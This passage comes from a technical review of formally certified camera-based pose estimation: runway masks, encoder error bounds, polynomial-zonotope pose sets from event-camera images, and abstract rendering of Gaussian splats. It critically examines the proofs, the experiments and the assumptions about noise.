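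They divide the possible states into regions and use mixed monotonicity to bound every pixel of the camera network over each region. Some pixels stay at 0 for every state in the region. The others form a mask that covers every place where the runway could appear. (The study defines the mask as a product of images, which would keep only the pixels that are 1 in all of them. The proof needs the union, which the 2026 work uses.)

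At run time, the software keeps only the part of the camera image inside each region's mask. It then checks whether the remaining pixels form a line that the camera could see from that region, using the Hough transform, a standard way of describing a line by its angle and its distance from a corner of the image. The aircraft is in the region whose masked image passes this check.

The error bound follows from the size of the region. Let h be the function that turns the aircraft's state into the image coordinates of the ends of a runway edge. In these coordinates, each region is a box that extends δ in every direction from its centre. Two points in the same box differ by at most 2δ in each of the four coordinates, so the straight-line distance between them is at most √4 × 2δ = 4δ. If a change of one pixel in the coordinates changes the state by at most L_h, then

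‖ξ − ξ̂‖ ≤ 4 L_h δ

where ξ is the true state and ξ̂ is any estimate in the same region. An ordinary, unverified neural network can supply the estimate. If it lies inside the region, the software keeps it, and otherwise it uses the region's centre. Santa Cruz and Shoukry compare this arrangement to a shield, since wrong estimates never get past it.

L_h is the error in metres that each pixel of error causes, as described in the first section, and it grows quickly with distance. For that section's 20 m marking, with δ at half a pixel, the bound would be at least 4 m from 100 m away and at least 36 m from 300 m away.

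The theorem requires that nothing else in the image look like a runway and that no clutter touch the mask of the correct region. A single stray bright pixel inside the mask violates the second condition. Iₙ can add bright pixels but not remove them, so the theorem also doesn't cover a runway edge with a gap in it.

### Two errors from 1,320 images

The team tested the estimator indoors on a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. They used an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness, so moving edges stand out against a blank background. Its images are therefore much closer to the 0-or-1 model than ordinary photographs are. A motion-capture system recorded the camera's true position.

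The tested states cover altitudes of 0.8 to 1 m, distances of 1.6 to 1.8 m and pitch angles of 0.5 to 0.7 radians, with the sideways position fixed at 0. The team divided this range into 27 regions. Preparing the filters took about 20 minutes per region on an Apple M1 Pro processor, or about 9 hours for all 27. Dividing the range of each of a pose's six numbers into three parts would give 729 regions, which would take about ten days.

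The camera recorded 1,320 images of 640 × 480 pixels. Santa Cruz and Shoukry show the filter's results on two of them and report errors of 0.0777 and 0.045, in a measure that combines metres and radians. They say both errors are below 4L_hδ, but they don't give L_h, so readers can't calculate the threshold. In the theorem, δ is in pixels, but in the experiment they use δ = 0.1 to divide the altitude, distance and pitch directly.

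These errors look small mainly because the range is small. A program that always output the middle of the range would have an average error of about 0.096 if all states in the range were equally likely. Two images are far too few to show how much the estimator improves on that.

The filter does seem useful in itself, though the evidence again comes from only one of the two images. On that image, a standard line detector also found several lines that weren't part of the runway, while the masks removed the surrounding objects.

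### Training on images from a formula

In January 2026, the group extended the approach to all six numbers of a pose and to more complicated flat objects. The new framework has a decoder that turns a pose into an image and an encoder that turns an image back into a pose. An autoencoder, a common type of neural network, has the same parts in the opposite order.

An engineer describes the object as a set of polygons, and the camera formula fixes all the decoder's weights, so the decoder isn't trained. The decoder projects the corners of each polygon and fills in every pixel that lies on the same side of all its edges, using the same absolute-value trick as the 2022 network. Logical operations then combine the polygons. For instance, the border of a stop sign consists of the pixels inside a large octagon but outside a smaller one. The group calls this a geometric generative model. For runway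 markings with 16 polygons, at 640 × 480 pixels, the model has about 60 million nodes.

The encoder is an ordinary trained network with layers of 256, 200 and 6 neurons. It learns from images that the decoder generates at random poses, so every image has an exact label.

To bound the encoder's error, the group tests it on a grid of poses. Call the decoder D and the encoder E, and let ε be the largest error found on the grid. If every pose ξ has a grid pose ξ′ within a distance η, the triangle inequality gives

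‖E(D(ξ)) − ξ‖ ≤ ‖E(D(ξ)) − E(D(ξ′))‖ + ‖E(D(ξ′)) − ξ′‖ + ‖ξ′ − ξ‖

The middle term is at most ε and the last is at most η. The first measures how much the estimate can change between neighbouring poses. If the decoder's output changes by at most L_D per unit of pose, and the encoder's by at most L_E per unit of image, that term is at most L_D L_E η. So

error ≤ η (L_D L_E + 1) + ε

The published theorem replaces η by δ + η, where δ now stands for the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. No estimator can distinguish such poses, so its error is at least δ/2 for at least one of the two poses that are farthest apart. The group's numerical example leaves δ out.

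If noise changes at most n pixels, the bound grows by L_E √n. These pixels can be anywhere in the image, so the bound covers a cluster along the edge of a sign as well as scattered specks. The group notes that a large obstruction or a general change of light would affect more than n pixels.

### The bound on the vehicle sign

The main numerical test used a sign for slow vehicles, 14 by 16 inches, with no other object in view and with computer-generated images. The distance varied from 1 to 3.5 m and each of the three angles from 0.01 to 0.1 radians. Over a million random poses, the average error was 0.181, and 99.99% of the errors were below 0.65. With η = 0.01, L_D L_E = 6.45 and ε = 0.84, the bound is

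0.01 × (6.45 + 1) + 0.84 ≈ 0.91

The group considers the bound validated because the largest test error, 0.845, is below it. But the bound is little more than that error plus 0.07, so it would have been surprising if the error had exceeded it.

The bounds for the separate coordinates are more informative. The third column of the table, calculated from the ranges alone, gives the worst error of a program that ignores the image and always answers with the middle of the range.

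| Coordinate | Range | Always answering the middle | Largest test error | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| y | 0.33 to 0.6 | 0.135 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| z (distance) | 1 to 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Each angle | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Only the distance guarantee in the table is useful. For every other quantity, the certified bound is more than twice the error of the program that doesn't use the image. The largest test errors for x, y and the angles equal the full widths of their ranges. The network may have placed the camera at the wrong end of the range at least once, or these figures may be upper limits rather than measured errors.

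The group reports a grid of about 4.7 million poses, but a spacing of 0.01 in all six coordinates would require about 290 million. They probably used a spacing of 0.02, which gives 4.6 million. Every pose would then be within 0.01 of a grid pose in each coordinate, but the straight-line distance between them could be as large as 0.024. Using that distance in the formula would raise the bound from 0.91 to about 1.02.

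### A camera that jumps

A deeper problem with the proof is that L_D can't be finite for images made of zeros and ones. A pixel on the edge of the sign can switch from 0 to 1 after an arbitrarily small camera movement, so the change in the image per unit change in pose is unbounded.

The group's own object detector illustrates the problem. To decide whether the sign is present, it takes the encoder's estimate, generates images for a grid of poses around it, spaced less than 1/L_D apart, and looks for a match. According to the proof, the images from a pose and its nearest grid pose then differ by less than one pixel, so they must be identical. If this were true, one could move from any pose to any other in steps this small without the image ever changing, and the sign would look the same from everywhere.

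The 6.45 figure must therefore describe something other than the exact 0-or-1 decoder, perhaps a smoothed version or the changes seen between sampled images. The value 0.91 is a plausible estimate of the worst error, but it has not been proven to be a bound.

The argument looks repairable. One could use reachability analysis to find the largest number of pixels, m, that can change between a pose and its nearest grid pose. The first term of the inequality would then be at most L_E √m, with no need for L_D. The bound might become much larger, because moving the camera 1 cm sideways at a distance of 2 m shifts the whole sign by nearly 3 pixels and changes hundreds of pixels along its edges. One could also use a camera model that draws edge pixels in grey, so that the image changes continuously, but real images would then have to match those grey values.

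### Clutter around the object

For scenes with other objects, the group again divides the poses into regions and makes a mask for each. The object detector then runs on each masked image in place of the earlier line check.

The guarantee depends on how much clutter gets through the mask of the correct region. If none does, the theorem guarantees a single estimate within the bound for clean images. If some clutter gets through but stays within the noise budget, the software may return several candidate poses, at least one of which is within the larger bound for noisy images. This second guarantee is more realistic, but it is weaker because the aircraft or vehicle would need some other way to choose between the candidates.

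Guaranteeing a single estimate also requires that no image from one region pass the check for another. This is hard to satisfy at the borders, because two very close poses on either side of a border usually produce the same image, and both regions should accept it. Overlapping regions and a rule for merging neighbouring estimates would solve this but make the bound slightly larger.

The experiment uses the same model runway, event camera and range of poses as the 2023 study, again with 27 regions and 1,320 images. The group shows selected frames with the clutter removed, gives the estimated pose and error for each, and reports that these errors are within the certified bounds. Selected frames can't show how often the method fails. The pitch, altitude and distance each vary by only 0.2, so any guess within that range would be off by less than 0.35, well within a bound such as the 0.91 for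 the sign.

### Do real images match the formula?

All the guarantees assume that the camera produces exactly the image the formula predicts, apart from a limited amount of noise or clutter. The 2022 study has no real images, so it offers no evidence for this assumption. The later work has some real images, which suggest that the match is close but not exact.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the 2026 decoder's images of the vehicle sign with real images from the event camera. At full resolution, the corners were up to about 3 pixels apart. Lens distortion, imperfect calibration or small errors in the motion-capture system could all cause this difference. The description isn't entirely clear about which images the group measured, but an error of 3 pixels is unlikely between a decoder's images and its own corners.

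At a distance of 3.5 m, the 14-inch side of the sign spans about 54 pixels. If both ends are 3 pixels too far in, it spans 48, and the sign appears to be 3.94 m away. This 0.44 m error is about half the certified bound for distance, before any error from the encoder. Hundreds of pixels along the sign's edges would also differ from the formula, and the noise budget would have to cover them all.

The group found that the mismatch fell below one pixel at a resolution of 60 × 30. This drop doesn't mean that the model fits better, because the same physical error spans fewer pixels when each pixel is about 11 times as wide and 16 times as high as at full resolution.

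The 2023 experiment also departs from its theorem. In the theorem, the correct region is the one whose masked image matches a possible runway line exactly, with a mismatch score of zero. In the experiment, Santa Cruz and Shoukry choose the region with the smallest score. This is sensible for real images, but the theorem doesn't cover it, and noise could give the wrong region the smallest score. Event cameras are also likely to leave gaps in the runway edges, because an edge that slides along its own length causes few changes in brightness.

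The formula also needs checking. At the middle of the tested range (altitude 0.9 m, distance 1.7 m), the published equations put the near end of the runway about 40 pixels outside the image. The filter evidently found the runway, so the software presumably defines position or pitch differently from the equations. Anyone relying on the proof would need to know which definition it uses.

The group could remove most of this uncertainty with data it already has. The motion-capture system recorded the true pose for the real images, so the decoder can generate the ideal image for each of the 1,320 frames. The group could then count the missing and extra pixels inside the correct mask and report how many frames stay within the noise budget. This would measure how often the central assumption holds, at least for one room and one camera. It would also help the approach of Ladner and colleagues, which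 computes a set of poses without a learned estimator but still needs a noise budget.

The match would probably be worse outdoors, because real runways have worn paint, tyre marks, shadows and lights, and an ordinary camera records shades of grey. Photorealistic scene models can represent more of this detail, but they are harder to bound, and a proof based on one would still depend on how well the model matches the real scene.

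## Runway markings and a vehicle sign: certified pose sets from event-camera images (2026)

The landing estimators built on a modelled camera still contain a trained network, and the bound on that network's error is the weakest part of their proof. Ladner and colleagues use no learned detector, and their method needs no training data. It applies set computations developed for verifying neural networks directly to the camera equations.

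The method needs the exact shape of a target, such as the number painted on a runway, and a black-and-white image of it from an event camera. It returns a certified pose set. The aim is to make this set as small as possible, since returning every possible pose would also meet the guarantee. Ladner and colleagues released the work in February 2026, and it appears in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Computer Aided Verification. Shoukry, one of the three authors, also co-developed the landing estimators.

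The software does most of its work before the camera takes an image. It divides the range of possible poses into boxes, often thousands of them, and computes which pixels the target could light up for poses in each box. When an image arrives, the software discards the boxes that could not have produced it and trims the rest.

### Sine and cosine over a range of angles

A box gives each of the six pose numbers a range. The camera equations use the sine and cosine of the three angles, so the first step is to bound those functions over a range of angles.

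Ladner and colleagues give the example of an angle θ between 30° and 90°. They write it as θ = 60° + 30°·ε, with ε between -1 and 1. They fit a straight line to each function over this range and compute the largest distance between the line and the curve:

sin θ = 0.8061 + 0.2540ε, plus or minus 0.0602

cos θ = 0.4634 − 0.4399ε, plus or minus 0.0374

Taken separately, these bounds are looser than necessary. The first allows sines up to 1.12, although a sine can't exceed 1. But both formulas contain the same ε, so together they capture that the cosine falls as the sine rises.

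Suppose a target has a corner at (1, 1) and turns by θ in its own plane. The corner's new height is sin θ + cos θ, which lies between 1 and 1.41. Adding exact but separate intervals for the sine and cosine gives [0.5, 1.87]. Adding the two formulas instead gives 1.2695 − 0.1859ε, plus or minus 0.0976, or [0.99, 1.55], which is less than half as wide.

### From a box of poses to an image

The full rotation matrix is the product of three rotations, one for each angle, so the software has to multiply uncertain quantities. For example:

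(0.9 + 0.1ε₁)(0.8 + 0.2ε₂) = 0.72 + 0.08ε₁ + 0.18ε₂ + 0.02ε₁ε₂

An ordinary zonotope has no place for the last term and would have to replace it with a new, unrelated unknown. A polynomial zonotope keeps it. Its general form is

x = c + Σᵢ gᵢ · (a product of powers of ε₁, …, ε₆) + Σⱼ hⱼβⱼ

The six ε's describe the pose. The β's, also between -1 and 1, describe approximation errors such as the 0.0602 above.

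The software multiplies the rotation matrix by each corner of the target, adds the uncertain translation and applies the focal length. To divide by depth, it encloses 1/Z with a line and an error, as it did for the sine. This gives a small region of the image for each corner, written in the same six ε's as the pose. The camera equations have a small, fixed number of operations, so these formulas stay much shorter than those for a deep network.

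Next, the software draws straight lines around the regions where each polygon's corners could be. For each chosen direction, it finds the farthest point any corner could reach and puts a line there. Ladner and colleagues found little benefit in using more than about three directions per corner. Every pixel that touches the enclosed area lights up in what they call the outer-approximative image. This image contains every pixel the target could light from any pose in the box, and usually some others.

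The boxes vary in size. The software starts with the whole range of poses and splits a box whenever the nonlinear terms and errors are too large compared with the linear part of the formulas. In the boxes used in the experiments, these terms and errors averaged 18.6% of the size of the linear part.

### Discarding boxes

The runway marking from the first section makes a small example. It is 20 m long and faces a camera with a focal length of 250 pixels. To keep the example to two unknowns, let only the distance z and the sideways position x vary. With pixel positions measured from the centre of the image, the two ends appear at

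u = 250(x + 10)/z on the right,  u = 250(x − 10)/z on the left

Suppose the true pose is x = 1 m and z = 98 m, and each pixel extends 0.5 on either side of its number, so pixel 28 covers 27.5 to 28.5. The ends then fall at 28.06 and -22.96, and the camera lights pixels -23 to 28.

One box covers distances of 115 to 125 m and sideways positions of -2 to 2 m. In that box, the marking's right end can't reach beyond pixel 26.1, but pixel 28 is lit, so the software discards the box. A box with distances of 70 to 80 m passes this test because the marking would cover all the lit pixels. It fails another test because the marking's left end would be at least 25 pixels left of centre, where the image has no lit pixels.

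These tests compare stored black-and-white images, which takes little time. They never discard the box that contains the true pose, as long as the image has no noise and shows only the target.

### Trimming a box with witness pixels

The box with distances of 95 to 105 m and sideways positions of -2 to 2 m passes both tests. Write z = 100 + 5ε₁ and x = 2ε₂. The set computation gives

right end = 25.03 − 1.25ε₁ + 5.01ε₂, plus or minus 0.29

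left end = −25.03 + 1.25ε₁ + 5.01ε₂, plus or minus 0.29

The 0.29 covers the product ε₁ε₂ and the error from dividing by depth.

The software now looks for the pixels that could contain each end, which Ladner and colleagues call witness pixels. The safe choice is to take every lit pixel in the region where the end could be. For the right end, that region runs from about pixel 18 to 32, so lit pixels 18 to 28 all qualify. This narrows the sideways position to between 0 and 2 m but does not narrow the distance.

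A better choice uses the fact that a corner of a convex shape has to lie on the edge of the lit area. In a noise-free image, the right end must be in pixel 28 and the left end in pixel -23. A point anywhere in a pixel lights the whole pixel, so the software allows half a pixel on each side of the pixel's centre. It also has to allow for the 0.29 of error:

2.18 ≤ −1.25ε₁ + 5.01ε₂ ≤ 3.76

1.24 ≤ 1.25ε₁ + 5.01ε₂ ≤ 2.82

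Neither line alone limits the distance, because a sideways shift can make up for a change in distance at one end of the marking. But a shift moves both ends the same way, while a change in distance moves them in opposite directions. Both lines use the same ε₁ and ε₂, so the software can combine them to find that the sideways position must be between 0.68 and 1.31 m and the distance between 95 and 101.3 m. These ranges contain the true values of 1 m and 98 m.

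Working back from a condition on a function's output to a set of possible inputs is called a preimage enclosure, and the technique comes from neural network verification. Split the formula for a corner into a centre c, a linear part Gε and a remainder r. If the corner has to satisfy Au ≤ b, then

AGε ≤ b − Ac + (the largest possible size of Ar)

The remainder makes the condition looser, so the software removes a pose only if it fails the condition for every possible value of the remainder. The published formula for the remainder includes the nonlinear terms but omits the separate β terms. The proof refers to a standard step that would include them, so the omission is probably a notation error. A program that left them out could remove the true pose.

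Real targets have corners in two dimensions, which makes the edge of the lit area harder to find. The software uses this shortcut only when a corner's region doesn't overlap that of another corner or polygon. Otherwise it takes the safe option and does no tightening, as with the inner corners of a painted 0.

In noise-free images, Ladner and colleagues can sometimes rule out edge pixels as corner locations too. Near a corner, the target's outline has to pass through all the lit edge pixels. The software tries each pixel as the corner and draws a triangle from it to the two outermost edge pixels. If the triangle misses another lit edge pixel, the corner can't be in the pixel being tried.

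### Why the true pose stays inside

The proof assumes that the true pose lies in the range of poses considered, so at least one box contains it. The stored image for that box contains every pixel the true pose can light, so the filter keeps the box. Each corner's true location is inside one of its witness pixels, so the true pose satisfies all the inequalities. The final answer combines what remains of the boxes, so it contains the true pose.

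Here the software computes the error of every approximation and adds it to the bounds. The two parked-airplane studies calculate their pose limits from a linear approximation of PnP, without proving a bound on its error.

The theorem as published covers only images without noise. Ladner and colleagues define a noise budget, τ, as the largest number of pixels that may differ from the ideal image, but the published filter does not account for it. One stray lit pixel in a corner of the image would make the software discard the correct box. Discarding a box only when more than τ lit pixels fall outside its stored image would fix this, because at most τ can fall outside if the box contains the true pose. Their tests on noisy images must have used a similar rule, because a strict filter would have discarded nearly every box.

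### Simulated landings

In the main simulation, a 200 × 200 pixel camera with a focal length of 250 pixels faces a runway. The poses cover 100 m sideways, 200 m vertically and distances from 50 to 350 m, assuming the positions are in metres. One angle varies from 0° to 90° and the other two from -5° to 5°. The team tested 100 random poses for each of three targets: the runway number 30, the letter R and a set of stripes. The certified set contained the true pose every time.

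The table shows the averages. Volume is the share of the pose range that remains in the certified set.

| Target | Boxes | Preparation | Boxes left after filter | Volume after filter | Final volume | Time for filter | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5,979 | 1.86 h | 41.6 | 1.29% | 0.16% | 0.23 s | 2.81 s |
| R | 3,966 | 0.53 h | 28.5 | 4.28% | 0.30% | 0.12 s | 2.10 s |
| Stripes | 1,405 | 0.17 h | 30.8 | 4.82% | 0.64% | 0.05 s | 2.10 s |

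Trimming the boxes reduces the volume by a factor of 7 to 14. By Ladner and colleagues' figures, it takes at least 12 times as long as the filter alone, though they write that it barely increases the computation time. Every average time in the main experiments is above 2 seconds, though they conclude that the method localizes an agent in "just over a second". The closest figure is 1.47 seconds, from a separate test with images of 100 × 100 pixels.

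An airliner landing at 70 m/s travels 150 to 200 m in the time the calculation takes, so the certified set describes where the aircraft was. The software runs in MATLAB on an ordinary processor. The team expects a faster programming language and a graphics card to speed it up, which seems likely because most of the work consists of independent matrix operations.

Raising the resolution from 100 × 100 to 500 × 500 pixels also triples the time, to 4.50 seconds, even though the number of boxes left after the filter hardly changes. The certified sets should be tighter, because the average number of witness pixels falls from 3.8 to 2.8 and each pixel is smaller, but the team doesn't report the sets' volumes in this test.

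The perfect score is weak evidence of how the method would perform with real cameras, because the simulated images come from the same formula that the proof uses. A failure would have meant a mistake in the mathematics or the software.

### What a volume of 0.16% means

A pose has six numbers, and a set of poses with a small six-dimensional volume can still span a wide range in each. If every range shrinks to the same fraction s of its original width, the volume shrinks to s⁶ of its original size. A volume of 0.16% of the original gives s = 0.34, so about a third of every range remains. The table applies this calculation to the smallest and largest averages from the landing test and to both results for the vehicle sign described below.

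| Test | Volume | Share of each range | Sideways, vertical, distance | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, 30 | 0.16% | 34% | 34 m, 68 m, 103 m | 31°, 3.4°, 3.4° |
| Landing, stripes | 0.64% | 43% | 43 m, 86 m, 129 m | 39°, 4.3°, 4.3° |
| Sign, denoised | 1.17% | 48% | 0.48 m each | 4.8°, 4.8°, 14° |
| Sign, raw | 5.54% | 62% | 0.62 m each | 6.2°, 6.2°, 19° |

These widths only illustrate the volumes. The real sets won't shrink equally on every axis, and Ladner and colleagues don't report the actual widths, even in their appendix. If two of the six ranges didn't shrink at all and the other four shrank equally, a volume of 0.16% would leave each of those four at 20% of its original width.

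The set's shape also affects how wide the pose ranges are. In the marking example, trimming leaves about 5% of the box's area. If both ranges shrank equally, each would be 22% of its original width, which is 2.2 m for distance. The actual distance range is 6.3 m, because the remaining set is a slanted diamond whose corners reach much further than those of an evenly shrunk box. This effect can be far stronger in six dimensions.

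But the averages probably make the typical landing image look worse than it is. For the number 30, the standard deviation of the volume is 0.41%, more than twice the mean, so a few images must have much larger sets than the rest. For example, 90 images at 0.03% and 10 at 1.3% would give nearly the same mean and a similar spread. If every range shrank equally, each would be about 26% of its original width for those 90 images.

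The bad cases are probably the distant ones. Ladner and colleagues note that the sets are tightest near the target and that many distant images look almost the same. At 300 m, a one-pixel change in the 20 m marking's length in the image corresponds to about 18 m of distance. Rounding can change that length by almost a pixel either way, so a single image of this marking alone leaves a span of about 36 m in possible distances, whatever the algorithm.

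It is also unclear whether the reported landing volumes cover the whole pose or only position. The caption of the landing results refers to the volume of the certified "position" estimate. If the figures cover only the three position numbers, 0.16% corresponds to 12% of each range, or 12 m, 23 m and 35 m. Six dimensions seem more likely, because the rest of the study defines the volume in terms of the whole pose. Publishing the width of each certified range would resolve the ambiguity and be much more useful to anyone designing a controller.

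Several images could narrow the set further. Given a rough estimate of how the aircraft moved between two images, the software can shift the first certified set forward and keep only the part that overlaps the second. Ladner and colleagues suggest this use but don't test it. In *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues compute certified sets for a robot that maps its surroundings while tracking its own pose, but they start from matched 3D landmarks instead of images.

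### The vehicle sign

The real-world test uses 138 images of a slow-moving vehicle sign, taken with a 640 × 480 pixel event camera. A motion-capture system recorded the true poses. The distance to the sign ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 m, and the other two position coordinates range from -0.5 to 0.5 m. Two of the rotation angles vary by up to 5° in either direction, and the third by up to 15°.

The certified set contained the true pose in all 138 images, with and without basic denoising. Denoising reduced its average volume from 5.54% to 1.17% and the average time from 3.39 to 2.14 seconds, because fewer of the 666 boxes passed the filter.

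The smaller figure has a weaker guarantee because nobody has proved that the denoising step keeps every pixel on the edge of the sign. If it removes the wrong edge pixel, the proof fails. Ladner and colleagues suggest improving the method with formal noise filters. Until the denoising is verified, 5.54% is the better measure of what the method can guarantee with real images.

### A noise budget of 3,072 pixels

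For the sign, Ladner and colleagues set the noise budget at 1% of the image, or 3,072 pixels, after measuring the noise. If the sign measures 14 by 16 inches, like the one in Santa Cruz and Shoukry's later work, its outline at 1.5 m is at most about 540 pixels long. An outline of that length, three pixels thick, would light about 1,600 pixels, roughly half the budget. The guarantee therefore has to allow for noise that forms the outline of a second sign elsewhere in the image.

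A budget this large also disables most of the witness-pixel tightening. Any of the outermost lit pixels near a corner could be noise, so the software has to keep the τ outermost ones as witnesses and add the edge of whatever remains. A region of 55 × 55 pixels has only 3,025 pixels, so every lit pixel stays a witness for a corner whose region is that size or smaller. In the marking example, keeping every lit pixel left the distance range at its full 10 m.

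A budget measured in one room may be too low under other conditions, such as dusk or full sun. *On the Theory of Bias Tuning in Event Cameras* (2025) explains that each pixel of an event camera stores a reference brightness and sends a signal when the light changes by more than a threshold. According to *Noise2Image* (2024), most false signals come from random variation in the arriving light in dim scenes and from leakage current in the pixel in bright ones.

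There are also only 138 images. Even if all of them were independent and within the budget, up to about 2% of future images taken under the same conditions could exceed it, at 95% confidence. Frames from the same recording are similar, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Missing edge pixels

The noise budget covers extra lit pixels and pixels inside the target that go dark. It doesn't cover dark pixels along the target's edge, because Ladner and colleagues assume that event cameras detect edges reliably. This is the most fragile assumption in the study.

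Suppose the camera misses the two outermost pixels at the right end of the marking, so the last lit pixel is 26 instead of 28. The same calculation gives a distance of 99.0 to 105 m and a sideways position of 0.28 to 0.91 m. The true values, 98 m and 1 m, are outside these ranges, but the result looks like any other certified set and gives no sign of the error. A larger error might eliminate every box, which would be easy to detect.

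*Microsaccade-inspired Event Camera for Robotics* (2024) reports that event cameras fail to capture edges parallel to the camera's motion. During a landing, this affects the long edges of stripes near the runway's centreline, which point almost directly at the place the aircraft is heading. The study's solution is a rotating prism in front of the lens, which keeps the image moving in a known pattern so that every edge produces signals.

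Corners are a particular problem. The proof requires a pixel to light up whenever the target touches any part of it, which the team calls reasonable for event cameras. But if a corner covers only 2% of a pixel, it changes that pixel's brightness by about 2% of the full contrast, which may be below the threshold. A more sensitive setting would detect more of these pixels, but *On the Theory of Bias Tuning in Event Cameras* explains that it would also produce more noise. That extra noise would use up more of the noise budget.

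The true pose was still inside the set in all 138 real images, possibly because the sets were loose. The test used only 666 boxes for the whole range of poses, so each corner's region was probably tens of pixels wide. If the region extends 30 pixels each way and the remainder is 18.6% of that, the inequalities have more than 5 pixels of slack. That would hide the effect of a few missing pixels, or of the 3-pixel mismatch that Shoukry's group found between its camera formula and a real sign. Smaller boxes would give tighter sets but remove this accidental protection.

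A deliberate margin would be safer. The software could assume that up to two pixels are missing beyond the last lit one and extend each witness region outwards to match. The certified sets would grow, but the guarantee would hold despite the failure in the example.

### Known target, known camera

The method assumes that the whole target is in view and that nothing else is. If one corner is outside the image or behind a parked truck, its region may contain no lit pixels, in which case the filter discards the correct box. Another object in view lights pixels outside the stored image, and a large object would light more of them than any reasonable noise budget allows. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's masks address such clutter, but Ladner and colleagues don't use them. They list weather and deliberate tampering with the target as further limitations. A copy of the sign at 90% of the real size would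 look like the real sign farther away, and the software would certify the wrong pose.

The equations can include some uncertainty about the camera and the target. If the focal length is uncertain, the software replaces its fixed value with a range, written as a centre and a generator. For an uncertain target, it describes each corner as a weighted sum of three reference points and lets the weights vary. The set computation then proceeds as before.

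Ladner and colleagues list this among their contributions but report no experiment with it. The effect on distance could be large, because the image depends on the focal length divided by the distance. If the focal length is uncertain by 1%, one image can't determine the distance to better than 1%, or 3 m at 300 m. In the marking example, a 1% error also moves each end by up to about 0.3 pixels, which doubles the error term. Lens distortion left after correction can also move an edge into the wrong pixel.

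## Moving the camera: bounding every image a scene can produce

Take an image with a single row of three pixels. From one camera position, a white dot on a black wall lights pixel 1. As the camera moves, the dot lights pixel 2 and then pixel 3:

(1, 0, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 0, 1)

Blending the first and last images equally gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is two dim dots with a black pixel between them. Pixel 2 is black in both images, so it is black in every blend, whatever the weights. A proof about blends, like the proofs for the parked airplane, therefore doesn't cover the image from the middle of the camera's path.

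Per-pixel noise can include the middle image only if every pixel may change all the way from black to white. The perturbation set then contains every possible three-pixel image, and the camera can never take most of them. *Verification of Visual Controllers* (2025) makes the same point about slight turns of a real camera.

The alternative is to start from a range of camera poses and compute the images. The landing estimators did this for flat black-and-white shapes. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to photorealistic 3D scenes. For a given range of poses, the method computes lower and upper bounds on the colour of every pixel, which together form an "abstract image".

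A single abstract image of the moving dot would still allow each of the three pixels to be anything from black to white. Cutting the camera's path into short pieces, each with its own abstract image, gives tighter bounds. While the dot stays within pixel 2, for example, the bounds can be exact.

### Rendering a cloud of Gaussians

The scenes are Gaussian splats, which software can learn from ordinary photographs. A scene consists of many 3D Gaussians, which are soft blobs. Each has a position, a colour, an opacity o and a covariance matrix that describes its size and shape.

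To compute the colour of a pixel at position u, the renderer first projects each blob onto the image, where it becomes a flat ellipse with centre m and a 2 × 2 covariance matrix S. The blob's opacity at that pixel is

a = o · exp(−½ (u − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (u − m))

The renderer then sorts the blobs by depth. If c₁ is the colour of the nearest blob, c₂ that of the next and so on, the pixel's colour is

a₁c₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂c₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)a₃c₃ + …

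so each blob counts less the more opaque the blobs in front of it are.

Li and colleagues enclose each operation between two linear functions. For a depth Z between 4 and 5 m, for instance, the division by depth satisfies

0.25 − 0.0625(Z − 4) ≤ 1/Z ≤ 0.25 − 0.05(Z − 4)

Z depends on the camera pose, so substituting Z's bounds gives bounds in terms of the pose. CROWN, a tool for verifying neural networks, repeats this substitution through the whole calculation. For a continuous operation, the gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks to zero as the pose range shrinks. Matrix inversion and depth sorting needed special treatment.

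### Inverting a matrix that is almost singular

The usual formula for S⁻¹ divides by the determinant of S, which is close to zero for a long, thin blob. In one example from the study, the entries of S vary by at most about 1%, but the bounds on the first entry of S⁻¹ run from 37.9 to 51.9. This loosens the bounds on the blob's opacity at many pixels, and therefore the bounds on the image.

Li and colleagues avoid dividing by an uncertain determinant. They choose a fixed matrix S₀ in the middle of the range and expand the inverse around it:

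S⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹(I + D + D² + … + Dᵏ) + remainder,  with D = (S₀ − S)S₀⁻¹

If the norm ‖D‖ is below 1, the remainder is at most ‖S₀⁻¹‖ · ‖D‖ᵏ⁺¹ / (1 − ‖D‖). For a single number S between 0.8 and 1.2, with S₀ = 1 and the default k = 8, this bound is less than one millionth. If ‖D‖ is too large, the software splits the pose range and tries again. In a 2 × 2 test case, the determinant formula gave bounds 1.22 wide, while the series gave bounds 0.70 wide, close to the width of 0.66 found by sampling.

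Very thin blobs still loosened the bounds, so the team retrained the Lego bulldozer scene with a penalty on thin shapes, which made the bounds much tighter. A proof would then apply to the retrained scene, and the study doesn't report whether that scene matches the original images as well as the first version did.

### Replacing the sort

Suppose two white blobs have opacities of 0.8 and 0.5 at some pixel. The second is always 1 m behind the first, but the camera may be anywhere between 4 and 6 m from the first. The pixel's true brightness is always 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

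A verifier that bounds each depth separately gets 4 to 6 m for one blob and 5 to 7 m for the other. These ranges overlap, so either blob could be in front. The opacity in each place of the sorted list then lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and the brightness bounds become

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6  and  0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2

The upper bound is brighter than white, because the calculation uses the more opaque blob twice.

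The solution is to compare the blobs in pairs instead of sorting them. Blob i contributes aᵢcᵢ, multiplied by (1 − aⱼ) for every blob j nearer to the camera. In the example, the two depths always differ by 1 m, so the order is certain and the result is exactly 0.9. The example is adapted from the group's follow-up study (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has the same main title, *Abstract Rendering*.

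If two blobs change order within the pose range, the bounds must cover both orders, so they widen. Comparing pairs also takes a lot of computation, since 100,000 blobs form about 10 billion ordered pairs. The software therefore processes the image in small tiles and the blobs in batches.

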